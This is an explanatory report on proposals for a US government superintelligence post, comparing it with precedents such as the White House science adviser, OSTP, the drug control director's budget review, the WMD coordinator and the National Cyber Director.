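# A US government post for superintelligence: proposals, precedents and existing AI offices

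## What the post would be, and where White House officials get their power

A superintelligence post in the United States government would make one national official responsible for AI systems that far outperform people and for the country's preparations for them. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a post titled "superintelligence adviser". The closest equivalents are bills and think-tank designs for related offices, and the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Donald Trump announced in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. These designs differ in what the official could do, and much of that difference depends on where the official's power would come from.

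### What "superintelligence" covers

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly every field that people care about. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that a chess program that beats every human player doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else.

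A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not it is superintelligent. Government documents mostly deal with frontier models because officials can examine them today, but even this term is hard to define. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a process for "covered frontier models" without defining them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies had 60 days to define the term based on what a model can do in cyber operations.

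In September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to use the name "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies the new name to everything that US law already calls AI, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. A bank's fraud filter seems to qualify. On paper, an official in charge of Super Intelligence would therefore cover a far broader subject than one in charge of superintelligence. The spelling helps to distinguish the two terms, since the tech industry usually writes one lower-case word and the order uses two capitalised ones.

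### Four jobs that proposals mix up

An adviser counsels the president but has no legal power to command agencies or companies. The modern version goes back to 1937, when a committee told Franklin Roosevelt that "The President needs help" and recommended a handful of personal aides. Roosevelt's order creating these assistants gave them "no authority over anyone in any department or agency", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014) recounts, and it barred them from standing between the president and the head of a department. Advisers today may be full-time staff, temporary appointees, or friends whom the president telephones. Temporary appointees are often "special government employees", who may work up to 130 days in a year. They are exempt from some of the ethics rules that bind senior full-time appointees, including a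 cap on outside earnings.

A czar is an official whom the president tells to coordinate policy on one subject across agencies. The informal title was already in use in 1942, when a newspaper cartoon showed Roosevelt's czars of prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne. Richard Nixon had an energy czar, and Bill Clinton had one for the Y2K computer bug. The title is a poor measure of an official's power, because reporters also use it for officials who hold posts created by law and were confirmed by the Senate. A witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2009 that the president alone appoints White House czars and that they ultimately answer only to him, though they may report day to day through the chief of staff. The Obama administration sent no witness to another Senate panel's hearing on czars that same month. According to the Wilson Center's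 *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge*, it sent a three-page letter saying that these staff were there to advise and coordinate.

A statutory office is one that Congress created by law, and a president cannot abolish it alone. Many directors of these offices must win a Senate confirmation vote before taking office. But the law often gives the office very little authority. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, has had a statute since 1976. Dean Ball, who worked there on AI in 2025, said in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that it "has no formal power" and controls no budget.

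A regulator has legal power over private parties. For example, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a commercial reactor, and the commission can fine the company or shut the reactor down. Order 14409 asks AI developers to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Developers may decline, and the order gives the government no comparable legal power over them.

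One person can hold two of these jobs. Michael Kratsios, for example, is both Trump's assistant for science and technology and the Senate-confirmed head of OSTP. But a proposal is incomplete if it relies on an adviser to achieve what a regulator could. It usually lacks the law that would give the post that power.

### Delegation, law and money

The quickest source of power is delegation, in which the president gives an official a task or some of the president's own authority. In January 2025 Trump signed an order on AI that named a "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto" as one of three officials who would write an action plan within 180 days. The three were also to review what agencies had done under President Biden's main AI order. A president can also delegate a power that comes from Congress. In July 2025 Trump gave the director of OSTP his authority under a 2019 law to appoint a member of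 an economic diplomacy group, and neither this nor the January order needed a vote.

Each of these orders, which are collected in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, also ends with a standard clause under which nothing in the order impairs the authority that the law grants to a department or its head. So if a czar whose power comes only from an order clashes with a cabinet secretary who is using a legal power, the secretary formally prevails, and the czar has to get the president to intervene.

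Delegated power can also end abruptly. Biden signed his main AI order on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Another Biden order, on AI infrastructure, lasted about six months.

Ball also describes an informal kind of delegation that no order records. He found that job titles below the top rank counted for little, and that influence went to whoever was useful in the room or was "holding the pen". Agencies sent in conflicting edits to the AI action plan, and the person drafting it settled the conflicts. For most of the process that was Ball, a staffer with no authority over any of the agencies. Such influence depends on circumstances the official does not control. When the White House reorganised its national security staff in May 2025, much of that staff's AI work passed to Ball by default. His office grew stronger inside the White House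 but, he thought, perhaps a little weaker against the departments, because it had lost a powerful ally.

An Act of Congress takes longer to obtain than a presidential order, but it is harder to undo. It can give an office duties that outlast a president, a right to information from agencies, or power over companies. Congress can repeal the Act, but the likelier danger is that a president leaves it in place and removes most of the office's staff. Julia Curlee, who ran intelligence programmes on the National Security Council staff until her dismissal in April 2025, describes this happening to the council in *The Purge* (Curlee 2026). The council has been established by statute since 1947. Its policy staff fell from 186 when Biden left office to below 50 by June 2025, without any change in the law. Congress had capped the staff at 200 in 2016 because it worried that the staff was growing too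 large, but had never set a minimum. Curlee is hardly a neutral witness, and Ball remembers the same reorganisation as an opportunity, but both agree that it happened and that it shifted power.

An office needs its own money to hire people, and it gains influence over agencies if it can affect their budgets. The strongest form of that influence is budget review, the power to examine agencies' spending plans on a subject, and sometimes to reject them, before they reach the president. An official with this power can bargain with agencies rather than rely on persuasion alone. AI orders have not given it to anyone new. Their standard closing clause also protects the budget functions of the Office of Management and Budget, which already has that power across the whole government.

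Congress can end a post it did not create by refusing to fund it. In spending laws of 2011 and 2014, it barred the use of federal funds to pay four of Obama's officials, including his assistant for energy and climate change and the director of his health reform office. The administration objected that a president may take advice from whomever he likes. That may be right as constitutional law, but an adviser without a salary has little institutional standing. A lack of funding can also weaken an office more slowly. Order 14409 came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury, which had to set up a clearinghouse for AI security flaws within 30 days, had not specifically requested funds for it in the coming year's budget.

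### Five questions to ask of any post

Titles and press releases make these posts hard to compare. Five questions get at what matters:

1. **Legal basis:** does the post rest on an Act of Congress, an executive order, or only the president's word?
2. **Reporting line:** does the official report to the president directly, or through someone else?
3. **Power over others:** what can the official make agencies or companies do?
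4. **Access to information:** what can the official demand to see, and from whom?
5. **Accountability:** who can question the official, cut the budget or end the appointment?

The national security adviser, the most familiar White House coordinator, has one of the most powerful jobs in Washington, but legally is an adviser attached to a statutory council. The National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council, in which the president meets the secretaries of state, defense and other departments, and gave it a small staff. The Act does not mention the adviser who now runs that staff. A scholar who worked with three holders of the job writes for USC Dornsife that the position is "neither enshrined in law nor accountable to Congress".

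The national security adviser reports directly to the president, who chooses the adviser without a Senate vote. Marco Rubio, who is also Secretary of State, has been the adviser since September 2026. Martinez (2026) notes in *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* that only Henry Kissinger had previously held both posts at once.

The adviser's power over others comes mainly from running meetings. The adviser chairs the Principals Committee, where cabinet members try to settle a question before it goes to the president, and deputies and staff chair the committees below. This gives the adviser a large say in which disputes reach the president and with which options. But the adviser cannot give orders to cabinet secretaries. Under George W. Bush, as Curlee recounts, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney frequently bypassed the process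 that Condoleezza Rice chaired. Under Obama, by contrast, two former defense secretaries accused the council's staff of micromanaging departments and contacting military commanders directly. The adviser's legal position was much the same in both administrations, but the president's support for the process had changed, and probably also the number of people working in it.

The adviser gets information largely through the staff, who are mostly career officials on loan from the CIA, the State Department, the Pentagon and the Treasury. They know what their home agencies have and whom to ask for it. On 22 January 2025 the White House told 160 of them to clear their desks. Curlee writes that for days, and in some cases weeks, the incoming appointees could not access vital intelligence programmes because the officers who could have helped them had gone.

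The national security adviser is accountable to the president and hardly anyone else. Congress approves the council's budget every year but does not routinely hear the adviser testify on matters of substance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), members have discussed requiring Senate confirmation for the post but have never adopted the requirement. The usual defence of this arrangement is that a president needs confidential advice from close staff. Rubio is a partial exception because he is also Secretary of State, a post for which he was confirmed by the Senate and in which he can expect to testify.

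### Why some people want one official, and why others doubt it

The practical case for a dedicated post starts with the number of offices that already share responsibility for AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the White House's Order 14409, assigns the secure release of frontier models to three departments: the Treasury, War (acting through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (acting through its cyber agency). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science assistant and the Commerce Department's standards institute. If those six disagree about whether a model is dangerous, somebody has to notice the disagreement and take it to the president. Years before anyone applied the general argument to AI, John Podesta, who led Obama's transition team, argued that problems that cut across many agencies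 need a strong central place in the White House, where people can agree on one strategy and someone is accountable for it.

The other reason is speed. Ball said that the White House chief of staff looks about ten days ahead, and that officials who need technical advice need it at once, on a subject many of them have no settled way of thinking about. An interagency committee that meets when it can is poorly suited to giving such advice. Some people in the industry also think the stakes are far higher than in an ordinary coordination problem. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are.

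Doubters reply that Washington would get one more coordinator without power. A scholar quoted in the Congressional Research Service's study of czars concluded that they "generally fail to find solutions" and muddle the lines of authority. Officials keep their legal responsibility but lose credibility to a czar who has no such responsibility. Senator Ernest Hollings complained in 1971 that he used to take a question about food stamps to the Secretary of Agriculture, but now had to find a man named John Price at the White House. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, has similarly objected that "free-floating" czars overlap with officials who already answer to a cabinet secretary.

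This is a judgement about a mixed record, and another scholar in the same study allows that a czar "sometimes achieves real success". The criticism applies most to the kind of czar the critics have in mind, who has only a title and a suite of offices. An official whose post was set up by statute, with a staff and a say over budgets, would be harder to ignore, but cabinet secretaries would have more reason to oppose creating the post.

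## The president's science adviser, from the Second World War to today

The president's science adviser is the longest-running precedent for a superintelligence post. Franklin Roosevelt had an adviser who did the job without the title during the Second World War, and Dwight Eisenhower brought a science adviser into the White House in 1957. Richard Nixon abolished the arrangement in 1973, and Congress restored most of it by law in 1976. The post's legal basis grew stronger over those decades, with little increase in its influence.

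### Bush, Truman and Sputnik

On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development by executive order, with the engineer Vannevar Bush as its director. Bush reported directly to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020). His office also ran much of the government's wartime research. In November 1944 Roosevelt asked him how the country could use that research effort in peacetime. Bush's reply, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, still shapes American science policy. It appeared in July 1945, three months after Roosevelt's death, and the new president relied on scientists much less.

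In late 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against building a hydrogen bomb. Harry Truman approved the project in January 1950. According to Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, he did so without first asking scientists any questions. In 1951 Truman created a Science Advisory Committee, but he housed it in the Office of Defense Mobilization and never asked for its advice. Its members nearly resigned together. Rigden, a physicist who also wrote a biography of the committee's later chairman, I. I. Rabi, clearly sympathizes with the scientists. Even so, the main problem in those years seems to have been that good advisers lacked access to the president.

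The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. When a reporter asked Eisenhower that autumn whether he might appoint a White House science adviser, he answered, "I hadn't thought of that", as Time's *The Nation Turnabout* recalled a few weeks later. On 15 October he met the committee that Truman had ignored. Rabi told Eisenhower that many policy questions reaching a president had a strong scientific component, and that he needed an adviser. James Killian, the president of MIT, added that the adviser should have a committee to support him.

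On 7 November Eisenhower announced on radio and television that Killian would be Special Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Later that month he moved the committee into the White House, enlarged it and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members would report to both Killian and Eisenhower ("to him and to me", as Physics Today quoted the president). Eisenhower did all this on his own authority, so a later president could undo it just as easily.

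### What gave Killian's committee its influence

The committee ran no programmes and could not give orders. Its eighteen members were leading scientists and engineers from outside government who served fixed terms and met every month except August. Its small panels each studied one question, consulted specialists and reported to the full committee. About half of the studies concerned national security, according to the Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975). Killian could see secret material. The Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977) lists a top-secret series among his office's files, as well as papers on how the office would receive intelligence from the CIA.

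The committee's work on a nuclear test ban shows what it could do. In June 1955 Eisenhower discussed the idea with Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, and all three opposed it. Killian later appointed a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe to study whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two countries' nuclear forces compared, and what a ban would do to the American weapons laboratories. After the panel reported in March 1958, the full committee recommended, with one dissent, a halt to testing in principle and talks with the Soviet Union about monitoring.

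Rigden writes that by then Eisenhower was listening to Killian's group more than to Strauss, even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed a ban. But Eisenhower had made a test ban a major goal by 1957. The scientists gave him technical grounds for a policy he already wanted, against advisers who had told him it was reckless, but they probably didn't change his mind. He left office without a treaty, partly because the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. The agreement was reached under John F. Kennedy.

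Guyford Stever, science adviser to Nixon and Gerald Ford, thought Killian and his successor, George Kistiakowsky, were arguably the most successful holders of the job up to 1975. Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, quotes an assessment that credits the White House scientists with helping to create NASA and making the first recommendations for an arms control agency. They also pressed for solid-fuel missiles, earlier warning of a missile attack and better photography from spy satellites. Stever adds that they stopped "some truly bad ideas" in military technology.

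Several things made this possible, and most of them are hard to write into law. Eisenhower wanted the advice and was comfortable with the people giving it. Many of them knew one another from Los Alamos and the wartime radar laboratory, and they worked as a team. They were also useful to the Budget Bureau. The appendix to *Advice and Dissent*, a study of scientists in politics, describes their main function as giving the bureau and the president independent advice, to check the agencies' sometimes self-serving recommendations. They also had little competition, as Stever recalls that the adviser and the committee were virtually the only people in the White House working on national security.

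### The 1962 office and its abolition

The science adviser first faced competition under Kennedy, whose national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, enlarged the National Security Council staff. That staff took over much of the defence work, while the science adviser took on the environment, food and eventually energy. These subjects had wider economic and political consequences, and Stever thought they rarely allowed the kind of firm technical answer that Killian's group could give about rocket fuel.

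Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, needed more staff. In March 1962 Kennedy sent Congress a plan for an Office of Science and Technology under a Senate-confirmed director, and the plan took effect on 8 June. The law already required the National Science Foundation to evaluate other agencies' research, but Kennedy argued in his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 2 of 1962* that the foundation could not coordinate agencies at its own level. The same objection applies to putting a superintelligence office inside a single department.

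The double role that still defines the job dates from this plan. As special assistant, Wiesner gave the president private advice and was not subject to congressional inquiry. But his new office depended on Congress for money and had to answer its questions. Stever calls the structure "chimerical" and says it caused some confusion but worked.

The office's legal protection was weaker than it looked. Kennedy had created the office through a reorganisation plan, a presidential proposal that took effect unless Congress objected. A president could use the same procedure to abolish it.

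Nixon's quarrel with the scientists became public in 1969, when he asked for money to build Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. He let it be known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgements rather than on his own science adviser, Lee DuBridge. A series of former advisers and committee members criticised the plan in congressional hearings, and one senator said he couldn't find a former science adviser who supported it. People connected with the committee also publicly opposed the supersonic airliner that Nixon was backing. They spoke as private citizens, but Congress had reason to listen to people who had advised presidents.

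In autumn 1972 the committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. Stever arrived late and found the members leaving. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told him. Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, resigned in the first week of January 1973, and on 26 January Nixon sent Congress a plan to abolish the office. Congress had 60 days to object and did nothing. One congressman told Stever, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants." The office closed on 1 July. Nixon needed no such plan to end the committee. He accepted its members' pro forma resignations and appointed nobody new.

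In his official explanation, a message to Congress printed in the U.S. Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), Nixon said the change would reduce the president's staff and that the National Science Foundation was now mature enough to take over the work. He estimated that closing the science office and a space council would save more than $2 million a year. He did not mention dissent. On military technology, he wrote that he would continue to rely primarily on the Defense Department, one of the agencies whose advice the White House scientists had existed to check.

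Stever, who was already running the foundation, received the title of science adviser. At first he was to report through the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz. A former committee member said in Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* that this might work better than the old system, because Shultz was responsible for the economy and so had a direct interest in civilian research. After other scientists complained, the White House announced in July that Stever would have a direct line to the president.

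Stever thinks it simplistic to blame the missile dispute alone. Lyndon Johnson had already begun to lose confidence in the scientists as the Vietnam War went on, and other White House offices had taken over parts of their work. Nelson Rockefeller, Ford's vice president, blamed the scientists, writing in a memo to Ford that as the office's allegiance to its constituency grew, "its effectiveness in serving the president diminished". These explanations are fairly compatible. By 1972 the office had lost its main subject and much of its access, so Nixon gave up little by closing it.

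### What Congress rebuilt in 1976

Within days of becoming president in August 1974, Ford told Stever that he wanted to restore the science office, this time through an Act of Congress so that nobody could abolish it as Nixon had. According to a letter sent to Ford's counsel that month, now in the Ford Library, most people who had studied the problem thought the arrangements in place since 1973 were insufficient. But Ford would not bring back the committee, since he knew how the last one had ended.

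The Act took nearly two years, mostly because of arguments over control. Holdovers from Nixon's domestic policy staff were reluctant to give up influence to a new office. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a stronger office. His bill of late 1975 would have let the director set funding levels and priorities for federal science programmes, and required the president to give reasons for rejecting them. Stever and every other senior official in the administration objected that this would let the director pre-empt the president. Kennedy gave way, and Ford signed a milder law on 11 May 1976.

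That law created OSTP, the current White House science office. Under its text in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Senate-confirmed director's duties are to advise the president, evaluate the federal research effort, and assist with budgets and coordination, none of which involves giving orders.

The difference from Kennedy's bill is clearest in the budget process. OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget first write a joint memo on research priorities. Agencies then draft their budgets with advice from OSTP, but OSTP does not review the drafts before they go to the budget office. It comments while the budget office negotiates with the agencies. The president, the budget director and the Cabinet make the final decisions.

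### One person, two titles

The 1976 Act left the president free to appoint other advisers, so the OSTP director can still also serve as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. That title needs no Senate vote, and Congress cannot require the president to grant it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), the directors under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Joe Biden held both titles. Those under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term held only the statutory title of OSTP director.

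The second title matters because assistants to the president are the small top rank of White House staff, and they generally see more of the president than other staff do. They can also give confidential advice, and the assistant for science manages the council that coordinates research policy across agencies. Dean Ball, the former OSTP adviser, told Statecraft that when all the assistants agree, even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist and must at least compromise. A director without the title has to persuade one of those assistants first.

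This arrangement reduces the science adviser's accountability to Congress. Congress can question an OSTP director, but administrations have claimed that close presidential advisers cannot be compelled to testify. Congressional committees have rejected the claim, as has the only court to address it directly. Still, a director who is also a presidential adviser has an argument for refusing to testify that an ordinary director lacks.

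A president can also leave the statutory post empty. Trump took office in January 2017, but the Senate did not confirm his first OSTP director, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, until January 2019. In the meantime Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official with a degree in politics, was "effectively Trump's science adviser", according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. The Act stayed in force, and the office kept working on about $5.5 million a year from Congress, the same amount it had received since 2014, but Congress had no confirmed director to question.

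Biden, by contrast, was the first president to put a science adviser in his Cabinet. But in February 2023 all four associate director posts that the Act allows were vacant, and officials who didn't need Senate confirmation were running the teams. Although the Act protects the office from being abolished as its predecessor was in 1973, it can't make a president fill the posts or take the advice.

### Working without formal power

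Ball said that OSTP has no formal power, and called this the predicament of everyone who has worked there. He said the office usually ends up as the "little brother" of the National Security Council, which has far more staff. Before settling into the job, he sought out people who had served at OSTP in every administration since Clinton's second term. He also took a former official's advice to visit in person the agencies he would deal with most. Tom Kalil, the second-ranking official in Obama's OSTP, kept a list of principles on his office whiteboard, including owning the document that everyone else has to comment on and solving other people's problems for them.

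Those methods can work. Within days of returning to office in 2025, Trump gave OSTP the lead role in writing his AI action plan, and the office produced it with a staff of 25 or 30, by Ball's estimate. Ball had heard that Biden's OSTP had about 150 people, and he argues that the smaller office achieved more. He was part of that smaller team, so his comparison deserves some caution. But science advisers have had influence with small staffs before. In the early 1960s, the adviser's full-time staff included only a dozen or so scientists.

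In the cases where access and expertise were enough to influence policy, the president already wanted roughly what the experts were offering. Eisenhower wanted a test ban, and Trump had ordered an action plan. Nixon, by contrast, had committed himself to the Safeguard missile defense system, which many of the scientists thought wouldn't work, so he turned to the Pentagon for a more welcome technical opinion.

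A superintelligence adviser would face the same problem as soon as the evidence went against something the president had promised. Members of Killian's committee had outside careers, so their livelihoods did not depend on pleasing the White House. This made their advice worth having, but it also meant Nixon could not stop them from testifying against him. An adviser who depends entirely on the president is easier to trust with confidences, but has more to lose by bringing bad news.

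Splitting the work between two bodies, as Eisenhower did, eases the conflict, but the law now protects the wrong one. OSTP was established by statute, while the outside panel, now called the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, rests on executive orders. The order Trump signed in his first term gave the panel only two years unless he extended it. The people best placed to contradict a president are therefore the easiest to dismiss. For a superintelligence post, Congress could reverse this by giving an outside panel its own statute, fixed terms and the right to publish, while leaving the president free to choose a close adviser. The panel would then survive a president who disliked its advice, though that president could still ignore its reports.

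## Posts created for a single danger: drugs, proliferation, cyber attacks and pandemics

The law of 1976 gave the science adviser an office, but no control over what other agencies spend. Congress has sometimes gone further to deal with a single danger. In 1988 it created a White House director for drug control who can reject agencies' budget requests. It later added a coordinator against weapons of mass destruction (2007), a National Cyber Director (2021) and an office for pandemic preparedness (2022), though none of these got as much power over budgets as the drug control director. Each of the four laws puts one official in charge of a danger that many departments handle, as a law on superintelligence would. The four posts have fared very differently.

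### How the drug control director can reject a budget

The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988 set up the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in the Executive Office of the President, a group of offices that serve the president directly. Its director must be confirmed by the Senate, ranks with the cabinet secretaries and serves as long as the president wishes. Current law, in the U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors*, bars the director from holding any other federal job. It also requires the director to appear before congressional committees to explain the administration's drug policy, whereas the science adviser can claim to be a confidential aide.

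The director's main power is budget review, which works like this:

1. By 1 July, the director tells each department what its next drug budget should fund.
2. Each agency sends the director its draft drug request when it sends the draft to its own superiors, before the Office of Management and Budget sees it.
3. The director decides whether the request is adequate to carry out the National Drug Control Strategy, the government's overall plan. If it isn't, the director writes back with the amounts and programmes that would make it adequate.
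4. The agency must put those amounts into the budget it sends to the Office of Management and Budget. It attaches a statement of what the changes will do to its other work.
5. The director checks that final request and tells Congress in writing whether it is "certified" or "decertified".

The law binds the agencies at the fourth step, but the budget office and the president can still cut whatever the director insisted on. If an agency refuses to comply, the director's main recourse is to tell Congress. Until 2018, Congress received the paperwork only when the director rejected a budget, according to *Drug Control* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The director must now report on every agency's budget.

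The director has further controls after Congress has voted the money. An agency needs the director's approval before it asks Congress to let it move more than $5 million, or more than a tenth of a programme's funds, to another use. If the director doesn't answer within 30 days, the request goes ahead, and the agency can appeal a refusal to the president. The director can also issue a "fund control notice", which sets when an agency may spend its drug-control funds and on what. Officials who ignore a notice risk suspension or dismissal, but only their own agency head can impose the penalty.

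The law also lets the director acquire data from agencies, but only request it from anyone else. Most intelligence spending is outside the system unless the president, or the director and the Director of National Intelligence together, decide to include a programme. A superintelligence office with the same exception would probably have no say over much of the National Security Agency's spending on frontier models.

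### What the power has achieved

By 2011 the drug office had rejected only one budget, according to GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011). It was the Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 1999, and GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) reconstructs the dispute from letters.

In the autumn of 1997 the Pentagon planned to spend $809 million on counter-drug work. The drug control director, Barry McCaffrey, wanted another $141 million, over half of it for reducing coca production in the Andes. Defense Secretary William Cohen called the request excessive and said he couldn't increase the Andean spending until Congress gave the Pentagon more legal authority. McCaffrey then refused to certify the budget. He told Cohen that federal law let him direct the Pentagon's counter-drug spending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight*. One of his officials told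 the paper, "We're doing this to make a point". The White House spokesman said the budget office would settle the matter "quietly" and "not in The Washington Post", according to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997).

McCaffrey appealed to the budget office and to President Clinton, and the Pentagon's request rose to $883 million, which gave him a little over half of the increase he had asked for. Emergency money from Congress later brought the total to $937 million, close to the $950 million he had originally wanted. The 1988 Act already required the Pentagon to comply, but it did not, so McCaffrey had to rely on the budget office, the president and Congress for the money.

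A quieter dispute that same autumn is better evidence that the power works. The drug office wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to expand grants for drug treatment, while the department preferred to fund research-based projects. In October, the drug office drafted a letter rejecting the budget of the department's substance abuse agency and requesting at least $450 million more. After two meetings, the department added about $192 million for drug programmes to a budget it had already sent to the Office of Management and Budget. Agency officials told GAO that this was unusual. The budget office kept the new treatment money but cut other prevention and treatment funding to $75.6 million below the previous year's level. It also removed every planned increase for the agency's mental health programmes.

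Most reviews that year changed much less. GAO studied four agencies closely and found that certification hadn't raised the proposed budgets of three of them, though Congress later gave all four more money. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Customs Service submitted smaller requests in the autumn than in the summer, and the director certified both. He also certified the State Department, the Agriculture Department and the US Information Agency before any of them had submitted a complete drug budget. Internal memos described a finding of adequacy as a collective opinion rather than a technical analysis.

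Officials at the drug office told GAO in 2011 that the power to reject a budget gave them valuable leverage in negotiations, though they rarely used it. The health department's retreat in 1997 supports their claim. But the office rejected only one budget in more than twenty years, which could also mean that directors avoided fights they might lose. Officials at five of the six agencies GAO questioned said the drug office's guidance was only one factor in their budget priorities, in most cases because their departments or the Office of Management and Budget made the decisions.

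Budget review also depends on having a director in place in time to do it. In 2009 the office held back its guidance until June because the Senate had confirmed a new director only in May. Three of the six agencies said they received the guidance after finishing their internal budgets. The disruption was worse in 2017 and 2018, when the office had no Senate-confirmed director and issued no National Drug Control Strategy. Without a strategy, it couldn't legally judge whether budgets were adequate to carry one out. Officials told GAO they had used other documents instead, including policy statements Trump made as a candidate.

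### A large budget and a small office

The drug office oversees far more money than it spends. Federal drug control funding was about $33 billion in fiscal 2018. That year the office had 65 full-time staff and an operating budget of $18.4 million, both the lowest in two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenTheBooks' *Office of National Drug Control Policy*, a profile by a group that tracks government spending, puts the office's outlays at about $20 million in both 2022 and 2023.

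Clinton gave the director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy a seat in his Cabinet in 1993 but cut the office's staff by more than 80 percent the same year, according to *How the Clinton Administration is Abandoning the War Against Drugs*, by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the administration. Barack Obama dropped the director from the Cabinet in 2009, and neither Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden in his first months restored the seat. In a review for Congress, *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role*, Sacco and Finklea (2021) concluded that it was unclear how much the office influences the agencies it is supposed to coordinate.

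The office has nonetheless continued to operate after the law that created it expired. Congress put expiry dates on the office's authorisation and let it lapse in 1997, 2003 and 2010. After the third lapse, the office operated under annual spending laws for eight years, until Congress renewed its authority in 2018. Its budget review was still running in March 2025, when ONDCP's *FY 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2025) set out the reports that agencies' finance chiefs must file each year.

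One reason for this may be that the office also gives grants to local police task forces and to community groups that try to prevent drug use among young people. Members of Congress have an interest in keeping that money flowing to their districts. But an official at one agency told GAO that the office may not be a neutral judge of which drug programmes deserve money when it runs some of its own. The office replied that its programmes were too small to compete with the others.

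### The coordinator against weapons of mass destruction

On 3 August 2007 George W. Bush signed a law that created a White House coordinator to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The measure was part of a larger package that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. Democrats had wanted such an office for years, according to Bosley's *White House Nonproliferation Office Created*.

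The post looks strong on paper. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of the United States Coordinator* (2021), the coordinator is the president's principal adviser on the subject, works on it full-time and can't hold another federal job. The coordinator writes a strategy with measurable targets for each department, oversees a joint budget and reports to Congress every year. The office's place in the White House doesn't affect Congress's access to its documents or staff under the law. The budget powers are vaguer than the drug director's. The coordinator is to ensure that the budget "adequately reflects the priority of the challenges", but the law doesn't specify what happens if a department's budget falls short.

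These details mattered little, because the White House didn't want the post. In June 2008, almost a year after Bush signed the law, the Boston Globe reported that the administration had no intention of filling it anytime soon. Reif (2008) discussed the report for an arms control group in *Time to Name a Coordinator for WMD Proliferation*. The administration argued that such a czar was unnecessary, according to Nukes of Hazard (2008), the blog that first published his piece.

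Nobody seems to have held the post as Congress designed it, although the evidence for the years after 2008 is thin. Presidents could cover the subject more easily under a separate law, the U.S. Code's *National coordinator on nonproliferation*, which only requires them to designate a coordinator who works under the direction of the National Security Council. Obama gave the work to Gary Samore, an aide on the council's staff who didn't need Senate confirmation. The 2007 law creating the post was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026.

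A drafting flaw made the post easy to ignore. A deputy is supposed to act as coordinator during any vacancy, but the deputy also needs Senate confirmation, so the office is empty if a president nominates neither a coordinator nor a deputy. The drug office avoids this problem because its deputy has not needed Senate confirmation since 2012. This allowed it to have acting directors in 2017 and 2018, although its budget review was weak in those years.

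### The National Cyber Director

Congress created another such post, the National Cyber Director, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Senate must confirm the director, who is the president's principal adviser on cyber policy. The director leads work to carry out the national cyber strategy and prepares the plans that agencies would follow in a major attack. The director must also report to Congress every year on threats and how well agencies are carrying out the strategy.

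The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* limits the director's power. The director reviews departments' cyber budgets and advises their heads on whether the budgets fit the strategy, but doesn't certify the budgets, and the departments don't have to change anything. The law leaves every department head's authority unchanged. It doesn't let the director interfere with criminal investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence work, or change the classification of secret information. According to Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, this leaves the director with no independent authority except the power to hire staff. The response plans also need the president's approval.

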